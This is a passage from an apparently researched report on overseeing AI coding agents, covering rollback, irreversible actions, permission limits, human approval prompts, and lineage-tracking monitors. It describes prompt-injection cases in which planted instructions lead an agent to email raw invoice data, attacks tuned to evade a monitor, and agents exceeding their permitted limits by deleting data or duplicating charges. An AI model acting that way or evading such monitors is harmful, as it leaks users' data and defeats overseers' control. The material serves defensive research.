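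In laboratory tests, undo has worked almost perfectly. *Aegis OS* (2026) reports that its system restored all 200 deliberately corrupted program files in about nine milliseconds. Chen and colleagues staged five kinds of agent failure, three times each. After their system rolled back the damage, work could continue in all 15 trials. Two standard commands in Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, failed in all 15, partly because they ignored new files that Git was not tracking. A third method, which also removed those files, succeeded in 12 but could not restore changed file permissions. Restoring every file may not be enough, since *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that any program still running will no longer match the restored files.

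The researchers in these tests knew that something had gone wrong, though a shop might not. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) reports that a prototype reversed all 20 failures in its tests. But the prototype restores the saved copy only if a command ends with an error, and otherwise discards it. If cleanup.sql deleted the wrong orders without an error, the prototype would discard the only means of getting them back.

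User reports are much less encouraging. Hapuarachchi collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in 38 coding agents and similar systems. These features included undo, resuming from a saved state, human approval and activity logs. Of the 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear. Of the 15 reports on features for undoing an agent's changes, one described a full recovery. Hapuarachchi stresses that these figures are not failure rates, because people mostly file such reports when something breaks.

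The reports are more useful for showing how undo fails. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that its undo feature reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it, and then restored the version from before the agent's change. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the file alone when they overlapped. Similarly, if the shop restored its live database to last week's version, it would recover the deleted orders but lose every order placed since then. The bounded call avoids this problem by working on a copy that nobody else is using.

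### Effects that nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Disclosed data fails the last condition. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, neither restoring the shop's backups nor deleting the message undoes the disclosure. The same goes for a public post that people have read, or a web request that another company has acted on.

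Irreversible actions are common. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 115 of them irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, he agreed with the draft label for only 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo.

A system can still delay or prevent an irreversible action. Chen and colleagues' system holds outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task, which gives a reviewer more information but offers no protection once the messages are sent. Patil and colleagues suggest limiting access, for instance by letting an agent read email but not send it. Their own system decides which services an agent may use by searching the user's request for the name of each service. This test is crude, because a user who writes "don't touch my bank account" has named the bank and might give the agent access to it.

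### Someone still has to set the limit

A limit on actions still requires foresight, but from the person who sets it rather than from the reviewer. Suppose the shop's engineer limits deletions to 100 customers but forgets that the database automatically deletes each customer's orders too. One permitted call could then destroy thousands of orders. A limit of 100 rows also would not protect a settings table where one row holds the tax rate for every sale. To set the limit well, the engineer has to know which records matter and how they are connected.

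Defenders of the view can reply that choosing limits takes an easier kind of foresight. The engineer has to know what is valuable to the shop but does not have to predict what the agent will do, and can spend a week on the question because no agent is waiting. This reply is good for familiar systems but weaker for new ones such as the particle accelerator. A mistaken limit also affects every action taken under it, whereas a reviewer who misjudges one script may judge the next one correctly. Engineers can reduce this risk by trying a new limit on a small part of the system first.

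People who write rules for an agent can easily overlook a way in which an action can do harm. Although fetching a web page looks like reading, it can leak secrets, because the address an agent requests can carry them to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent sessions to see which actions their rules would have held for approval. Rules that treated fetching a page as a possible leak would have held the relevant action in all 29 of the successful attacks that could be traced to a particular action, compared with 18 when the rules treated fetching as ordinary reading. The stricter rules added only 13 requests for approval to the 1,891 in harmless sessions, so in this case the protection depended mostly on someone having thought of the danger.

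Limits are harder to set for flexible agents. South (2025) observes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that deciding such an agent's permissions in advance conflicts with the principle of least privilege. Under that principle, an agent should get only the access its task requires. If nobody knows at the start which files the agent will need, the engineer has to grant too much access or interrupt the work later to grant more.

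A limit on each call also does not limit the total across calls. An agent limited to 100 rows per call can still change 60,000 rows in 600 calls, and harm can build up from steps that are each within the limit. Surapani and colleagues name limiting such totals as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

An agent can exceed the intended total by accident. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) cut the connection just after a server carried out an agent's request, so the agent never received confirmation. An agent that retries a request to charge a customer $1,200, for example, may charge the customer twice. Agents using a simple retry rule duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Across the three recovery methods tested, agents that could do a task under normal conditions completed it correctly 47% of the time after losing the confirmation.

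On three services, however, the server could recognise and ignore a repeated request. When the agents labelled their requests to make this possible, they recovered every time. The server enforced a limit of one charge, so the agents did not have to work out what had happened. The main study used small open models, but Sah and colleagues found that commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

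### What limits cost

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes nested limits, with a sandbox at the centre and restrictions on files, network access and spending around it. Tighter limits reduce both the damage an agent can do and what it can accomplish, so the designer has to find the tightest set that still lets the agent do its job. The paper does not measure how much usefulness the agent loses.

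Chen and colleagues measured this for their system. On 45 tasks they had designed to be risky, the average time rose 23%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, when every request for approval was granted. The increase came from waiting for approval, and without that wait the tasks took less time than before. On samples from two standard tests of ordinary agent work, the success rate stayed at 100% on one and rose from 87.5% to 90% on the other, a difference Chen and colleagues treat as noise. The limits did no visible harm to these tasks, but the system blocks some tools whose effects it cannot track, and the limits would do more harm to a task that depended on one of those tools.

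Saving copies takes time too. Yan's prototype lengthened the installation of a software package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. The paper reports this as a 14.5% increase, but it is 39%. Most of the added time came from copying a 250-megabyte folder, so the delay would be longer for a large project unless the system saved only what had changed.

A restricted set of actions can also make an agent more useful. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot study, compared agents that configured a computer network through different interfaces. Agents with high-level commands, which engineers had written and tested beforehand, succeeded more often than those with low-level commands. The study had at most 20 runs for each interface and could not separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of the engineers' work. It also provides no evidence that restrictions prevent harm, because no agent damaged the existing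 network through any interface.

The cost to the online shop depends on how much harmless work the limits rule out. Limits that hold the damage from the ten harmful actions to $40,000 save $460,000 in damage compared with having no safeguards. Each harmless action ruled out costs the shop $100, so such limits break even if they rule out 46% of harmless actions. They do better than the volunteers with a conventional prompt if they rule out less than about 32%, and better than Anthropic's two-stage reviewer if they rule out less than about 5%. These comparisons leave out the cost of review and of building the limits.

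In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, 7.2% of actions needed to leave the sandbox. If the shop's figure were similar, forbidding those actions would reduce its gain to about $388,000, slightly less than the $411,000 from Anthropic's reviewer. The shop could instead let the other 93% run inside the sandbox and have its reviewers check only the actions that need to leave it.

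## Whether reviewers miss harmful actions through inattention or through lack of knowledge

The shop's developer might approve cleanup.sql because she didn't read it, or she might read it carefully and still not see that it will delete the order history. If she didn't read it, the shop could show her fewer or clearer prompts, or use a model reviewer that doesn't get tired. If she read it and couldn't tell what it would do, an alert reviewer with the same knowledge would approve it too. The shop would then have to give her more information, refuse scripts she can't follow, or limit what scripts can do.

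Suppose a reviewer examines a share *a* of harmful requests, recognises a share *k* of those she examines, and approves all the rest. Her catch rate is then

h = a × k

A reviewer who examines 20% of harmful requests and recognises 90% of those as harmful catches 18% of all harmful requests. A reviewer who examines 90% but recognises only 20% of those catches the same share. Examining every request would raise the first reviewer's catch rate to 90%, but the second's to only 20%. The catch rate alone therefore can't show whether reviewers need to examine more requests or get better at recognising harmful ones.

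### Commands that are plainly dangerous

Anthropic tested reviewers on commands whose danger was visible in the prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

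The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

A model could recognise nearly nine in ten of these commands as dangerous, so missing information cannot explain most of the testers' failures. They either didn't read the prompt carefully or didn't know what the command would do. Because the danger was meant to be obvious, the study measures attention more than foresight. But Anthropic reports no check of whether the testers understood the commands. Someone who doesn't know that a particular option erases a disk could read the command carefully and still approve it.

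The change within sessions is better evidence of inattention. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They are unlikely to have forgotten what the commands meant in that time, so they were probably reading less carefully or had come to trust the agent. Hasty testers could also account for part of the fall, if they got through more prompts and so were more likely to reach the fiftieth. Even the early refusal rate is very low, so tiredness from repeated prompts cannot be the only reason testers approved dangerous commands.

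The testers may have done worse than developers do at work, because they had no projects of their own to lose and approving a deletion in a test environment did no real damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. These reservations are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but no independent team has repeated the comparison on developers' own systems.

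### What users refuse in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. Like OpenAI's refusal counts, the figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests users approved, but it gives a rough upper limit on how often they refuse harmless ones.

A reviewer with that 3% and the testers' 13.6% would be almost the same as the one who "sorts poorly" in the earlier example of 10,000 requests. She would save the shop about $38,000 before the cost of her time. At the 5% catch rate that testers reached late in a session, she would instead lose the shop about $5,000. That loss is probably overstated, since someone who has stopped reading will also refuse fewer harmless requests, but fatigue could easily erase the small gain from a weak reviewer.

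Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so the same people evidently do pay attention to some requests. Plans arrive less often than single commands and describe the work in terms users know, so users can compare them with what they wanted. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful actions, because they may also reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast with single commands suggests that people ignore command prompts partly because of how those prompts look. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in commercial products are a raw command on a single line.

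People's reports of their own care are less useful. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. If Anthropic's testers also looked more closely at deletions, their decisions did not reflect it.

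Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

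This comparison is weak evidence about why manual reviewers fail, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm was possible. The flagging could also distort the result. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged those six plus some harmless ones, for a total of 95 in manual mode and 250 in auto mode. Seriously harmful sessions would then make up 6.3% of flagged sessions in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, although the two modes were equally dangerous.

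### Whether fewer prompts are enough

If people miss harmful actions because they see too many prompts, showing them fewer should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested one way of doing this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action, and another left the decisions to a model. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

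The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. However, the group that used them blocked unwanted actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than people asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points lower than the model. The published counts imply rates of about 40% with rules, 60% with approval of every action and 54% with the model. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still made most decisions themselves. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group.

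So a person who sees fewer prompts doesn't necessarily judge the remaining ones better. But the experiment doesn't rule out fatigue in long sessions, since even 18 prompts is far below the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst. The groups also differed in more than the number of prompts. For example, people who had just chosen "ask" for a category may have felt that they had already dealt with its risks.

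The people who approved every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, and at least about as well as the model they were compared with. They had short sessions, everyday tasks and plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the actions they saw were unwanted. These conditions make it easier to pay attention and to understand the actions, so the two experiments together don't show whether attention or understanding mattered more.

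### Careful reviewers who still miss defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did before they accepted an agent's work. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had a blatant defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

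One silent defect was in a gym's billing code, which ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from what a member owed. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In another task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a gym's timetable, but it also merged classes that followed one another without overlapping. Participants fixed the billing defect in 75% of cases and the timetable defect in 8%.

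Participants readily identified the blatant defects, although Dissanayake and colleagues give no rate. Participants could not move on until the checks passed, so they had little chance to overlook these defects. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 attempts with usable results, or 39%, and in another four they recognised it but failed to fix it. A reviewer who approves or refuses actions only has to recognise a problem to refuse the action, so the comparable catch rate is 32 out of 71, or 45%.

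The other 39 attempts went wrong at different points:

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |

Only the six participants in the top row clearly did too little. The ten in the bottom two rows had worked out a specific risk and tested for it, so doing too little was clearly not their problem. The 23 general checks are harder to classify. Someone who asks the agent to "check the code" may not care enough to think of a better test, or may not know what a better test would be.

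More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often used AI agents did no better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. This difference is partly due to the time repairs take, so it does not show that five more minutes would have helped the others.

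Participants saw how their solutions had done between the first three tasks and the last three. They fixed 27.8% of silent defects before this feedback and 51.4% after it. They went beyond the supplied checks about 91% of the time in both halves, but their later checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Warning people that something may be wrong therefore seems to improve how they check, although practice could also explain some of the gain.

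A visible failure may have the same effect for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is at most weak evidence that one success makes reviewers relax.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how well people think they have checked (perceived oversight), what they visibly do (behavioural oversight) and whether they find and fix the problem (effective oversight). Perceived and effective oversight differed widely. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left a silent defect unfixed, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, this rating averaged 0.93 points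 higher for the one they fixed. A company would learn little about how many harmful actions its reviewers miss by asking whether they are confident.

Unlike a reviewer at an approval gate, these participants could run the code and spend several minutes on it. But they also had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more if the task had been serious. The task description and the code contained everything they needed, but many of them did not know which question to ask. This is a different problem from a prompt that leaves out the facts.

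### Attention that follows the agent

A reviewer can also be attentive but look only where the agent looks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with *dark patterns*, which are designs that manipulate people, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Their 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on eight others. Each task involved one of 16 dark patterns. In the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator and could pause it, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with its actions.

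People often did better when supervising Operator than when working alone. The share who avoided harm rose from 33.3% to 80% for preset options and from 45.5% to 81.8% for misleading questions. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show improvement in 10, no change in four, and worse results in two. People often avoided harm without noticing the manipulation, because they stopped the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

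Much of the credit may belong to the agent. In an earlier phase without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised participants later did worst on those five, with success rates from 25% to 81.8%. A person's approval was therefore least reliable on the tasks where the agent was most likely to leave the decision to a person.

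Participants also noticed manipulation less often when they supervised. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected and missed what the page said about the others. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent was doing something, which took up attention they could have given to the page.

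Some of the failures came from false beliefs rather than inattention. On one site, registration only appeared to be compulsory, and participants accepted it because other sites had required it. They saw the request and understood the words, but wrongly believed they had to register. Supervised participants avoided this trap 25% of the time, compared with 40% for participants who worked alone. With only 22 people divided between the two conditions, a difference on a single task could easily be due to chance.

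Better displays could direct a reviewer's attention to the right place. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed one for an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The display listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Twelve people each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used the new display for four answers and an ordinary record of the agent's steps for the other four.

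When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that this gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, since participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. But when they missed a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64.

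The new display marked each requirement as met, unclear or contradicted, based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. A busy reviewer may stop looking at that point, and even an attentive one may take the tick as evidence that the requirement was met. This was a small study of finished work, not of actions awaiting approval, but it suggests that a clearer layout isn't enough and that reviewers also need information that doesn't depend on the agent being right.

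### How much each cause explains

Public records of damage give another rough division. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and unexploited weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Six reports fall into both groups.

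One prompt in the second group showed only the command "python3 setup.py", so even a careful reviewer could not have told from it what the file contains. The 80 reports of automatic approval are less clear evidence of inattention, because nobody knows what the users would have decided if they had seen a prompt. Public reports also leave out damage that nobody noticed afterward, and reviewers are more likely to have missed that kind of damage before the action too.

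Inattention probably explains most of the failures on plainly dangerous commands. The classifier's 89% result shows that the necessary facts were usually available, and the testers' refusals fell by about 70% over a long session. However, an unknown share of the testers may not have understood the commands. These studies also don't support a single percentage for all approvals.

Lack of knowledge matters much more when an action looks harmless. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to recognise 39 silent defects. Inattention explains between six (15%) and 29 (74%) of these failures, depending on how one counts the general checks. In the remaining 26% to 85%, participants had tried but did not know what to test or how to read the result. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers knew they were judging requests and saw only twelve, but they also missed 55% of the malicious ones with a conventional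 prompt.

Lack of knowledge can also cause inattention. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to approve everything. If reading the prompts almost never helps the shop's developer decide, she has little reason to keep reading them. If she stops, she will miss the occasional prompt that does show the danger. Some of the inattention in these studies may therefore have resulted from lack of knowledge.

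A model reviewer is thus a good way to catch dangers that are visible in the request, and there is little reason to rely on a tired person for that. But a model that sees the same prompt as the developer would help much less with an action such as running cleanup.sql, whose harm depends on how the shop's tables are connected.

### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the effects of inattention and lack of knowledge, researchers would have to vary attention and information independently. They could recruit developers to work with an agent on copies of their own projects and randomly assign them to four groups. Two groups would work as usual, with long sessions and many approval prompts. The other two would have short sessions and earn money for each correct decision, with a penalty for refusing harmless requests so that refusing everything would not pay. In each pair, one group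 would see the ordinary approval prompt, and the other would also see a description of the action's effects, which the researchers would have verified.

The agent would request harmful actions at randomly chosen points, which would be the same for all four groups. In some of these requests, reviewers could see the danger in the command itself. In others, the danger would depend on a fact that the ordinary prompt left out, such as that no backup existed. Each group's false refusal rate would be the share of harmless requests it refused.

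The catch rates might come out like this:

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with verified effects |
|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 15% | 40% |
| Short, paid sessions | 50% | 90% |

In this invented result, better attention alone adds 35 percentage points, better information alone adds 25, and the two together add 75. The extra 15 points require both improvements, because verified descriptions of an action's effects help only the reviewers who read them.

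After a few of the decisions, the researchers would also ask the developer what she expected the command to do. If she had approved a deletion but could not say which command she had just seen, she had not read it. If she remembered the command but described its effects wrongly, she lacked the knowledge to judge it. If she knew it would delete the orders and approved it anyway, that would be a third kind of failure, which neither more attention nor more information would prevent.

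## Whether the harm can be seen in a single action

A reviewer who reads every prompt carefully can still approve a breach if nothing in the request looks wrong. In the invoice case that Hossain and colleagues describe, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to fill report.csv with raw invoice rows instead, and the agent then asks to email the file.

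A reasonable check would find nothing wrong with the tool, the recipient or the file name. The user also asked for a report to go to the auditor, so a reviewer who refuses only unwanted actions has no reason to refuse this one. To recognise the breach, the reviewer has to know which rows went into the file and compare them with a restriction the user stated at the start. A conventional approval prompt shows neither the rows nor the restriction.

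Hossain and colleagues call a violation *local* if the request and its arguments reveal it, as when an agent asks to email a stranger. The invoice case is a *cumulative* violation, because recognising it requires knowing the earlier steps. Whether a violation is local depends partly on what the prompt shows. If the reviewer could open report.csv, she would see rows where she expected totals. But if the user had told the agent to leave one supplier out of the totals, a total that wrongly included that supplier would look like any other number, and only a record of what the agent read would reveal the mistake.

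### Tracking what a file was made from

To catch such cases, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that uses *lineage tracking*. It records the ancestry of each file, meaning everything that may have gone into it. When an agent reads the inputs z₁ to zₖ and writes a new file z′, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

In the invoice case, report.csv inherits the raw invoice rows. If the agent copies it to final.csv and compresses the copy, both new files inherit the rows too, so renaming a file doesn't hide its origin. The monitor builds its record of where files came from using the tool calls it observes, and never relies on the agent's account of its own actions.

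Before an action runs, the monitor works out its combined effect, such as sending the auditor a file descended from raw invoice rows. It then returns one of three verdicts:

- *unknown*, if the record of how the file came about is incomplete
- *violation*, if the record is complete and the effect breaks the user's policy
- *allowed*, otherwise.

If the monitor could only mark a file as safe or as a violation, it would have to guess whenever part of the record was missing. If it marked such files as safe, an agent could pass data through an unrecorded tool and the result would still be marked safe. If it marked them as violations, reviewers would see many false alarms and might start to ignore real violations. When the monitor can also answer "unknown", the reviewer knows that evidence is missing and can look for it or refuse the action.

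A file's ancestry is not enough to judge it, because legitimate totals also come from raw rows. The monitor must also consider how the agent derived the file, and the user's policy can specify which transformations it allows. Without such exceptions, the sensitive label spreads to nearly everything the agent makes, a problem known as *label creep*. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in teams of agents that shared tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Once an agent had handled sensitive data, the system treated its later work as sensitive too. Adding agents and linking them directly slowed the spread, but the number of links to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. Even an ideal arrangement did not prevent label creep. The simulation used no language models, so it cannot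 show how quickly labels would spread in a real company.

A test in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) suggests that tracking labels of this kind can produce many errors. Fides, a system that does this, raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases in which no sensitive data had spread. It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data had influenced what the agent did without being copied. The paper proposes a rival system, which raised one false alarm and missed three cases on the same tests. But the rival raised false alarms in all 14 cases that used several sources or overlapping topics to confuse it, while Fides did so in nine.

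The usual remedy is *declassification*, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as a controlled exception that permits specified releases of sensitive information. A person can authorise the exception. She would have to decide whether totals computed from these invoices may leave the company, which is easier than deciding whether a particular email is safe.

### What reviewers did with more evidence

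Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people make better decisions when they can see this evidence. Each of their 80 volunteers used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface, and together they made 960 decisions. Besides the conventional prompt and the full log, Hossain and colleagues tested two other displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
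|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restrictions and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last display, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction verbatim and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. It also has a short statement connecting the request to its history. In the invoice case, the statement reads that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind this statement. The display does not show whether the action breaks the restriction, so she still has to judge that herself.

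Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, which cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Organising the same facts cut them by another 8.3 points. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated this second reduction at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The interval includes zero, and they describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance, so the study is only suggestive evidence that better organisation helps. At the observed rates, the online shop would gain about $238,000 on its 10,000 requests with the organised display and $213,000 with the log, before the cost of review.

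The organised display did no better when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. For example, an agent might copy rows into a worksheet, build a chart from the worksheet and put the chart in a slide deck. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. A sentence saying only that the deck came from raw rows leaves out the steps in between, which the reviewer may need to believe the claim or see why it matters. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain as a diagram or step-by-step derivation.

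Reviewers with the organised display also approved 7 of 40 local violations, in which the request itself revealed the problem, so better evidence doesn't guarantee a correct decision. The statement could also mislead reviewers if the monitor got the history wrong, as a green tick did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. Hossain and colleagues did not test this, but call for an experiment that deliberately gives reviewers wrong summaries.

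### Letting the monitor decide

The monitor can also block actions without human review. Hossain and colleagues tested it at 120 points where an agent was about to violate the user's policy. It identified 107 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It found 95.0% of the local violations and 86.2% of the cumulative ones. At 120 harmless points, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

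They then used it as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. With an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the share of malicious runs with an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. A second small model gave similar results.

The monitor relied on history to catch cumulative violations. The full version caught 69 of 80, but it caught 48 without the links between files and their sources, and only 16 without its record of earlier steps. Without the user's restrictions, it caught 30 and its false alarms tripled.

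These results depend on the monitor having a complete and trustworthy record of the relevant tool calls. When the researchers hid part of the record, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and agents completed 76.7% of harmless tasks because the gate blocked so many unknowns. An attack strategy designed to evade the monitor reduced the number caught to 60, and an attacker who kept adapting might reduce it further. The 120 violations were also scripted variants of only 24 attacks, so they provide less evidence than 120 independent attacks would.

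### What a gate can enforce by watching

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out in general which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions:

- Each run either follows or breaks the rule by itself, whatever happens in other possible runs.
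- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing it does later can repair the breach.
- Every breach occurs after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called *safety properties*. Each one forbids some bad event. "Never send the auditor a file containing raw invoice rows" is a safety property because the breach happens within a single run, at the moment the agent sends the file. A gate can therefore enforce it, even though the violation is cumulative. No gate can enforce "the agent eventually restores the payment service". The agent might still restore the service later, however long it has delayed, and refusing its actions won't make it do so.

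A gate needs memory to enforce a rule about earlier steps. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the gate has to store only one bit, which records whether the program has read a file yet. Without that bit, the gate can't tell whether a request to send a message comes before or after a file read, so it can enforce the rule only by refusing every message or every file read.

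A person who reviews an agent's actions remembers only the part of its history that she saw. If most actions run without review, as in OpenAI's snapshot, she may never have seen the agent copy the invoice rows, in which case her memory can't help her.

How much a monitor must remember depends on the rule it enforces. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that remember which events have happened but not their order. This is enough to keep a consultant who has seen one bank's files from opening those of a competing bank. It would not be enough for an online shop that allows a deletion only if someone has backed up the database since its last change. The monitor would remember that a backup and a change had both happened, but not which came last, and the deletion is safe only if the backup did.

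Limits on totals also need memory, because a rule that checks only the current request, such as the cap of 10 credits per transfer in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), cannot account for earlier transfers. Several agents may also need to share memory. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who authorises one purchase and an agent that passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one item. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the single permitted purchase for one agent before either can buy anything.

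*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind of memory on an agent that worked with a user's calendar and was allowed to disclose only a limited amount of information in total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that checked whether each action fitted the user's purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every breach and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. However, a second model never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the size of the benefit depends on the agent.

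Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step, can stop the program, and is protected from tampering. He points out that a rule against sending messages works only if someone has identified all the ways to send one, including obscure ones. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, the shop's gate can stop an agent from deleting a table, but it cannot stop time from passing while a customer waits for a refund.

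### Harm that no single run contains

Information flow is harder to control because it can violate the first of Schneider's conditions. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that arranges meetings. The user lets it tell other people when she is free, but not why she is busy. In one run, she has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, she has a confidential interview at the same time and it offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so either offer looks harmless on its own. But if the assistant chooses the slot based on why she is busy, its choice can reveal the reason.

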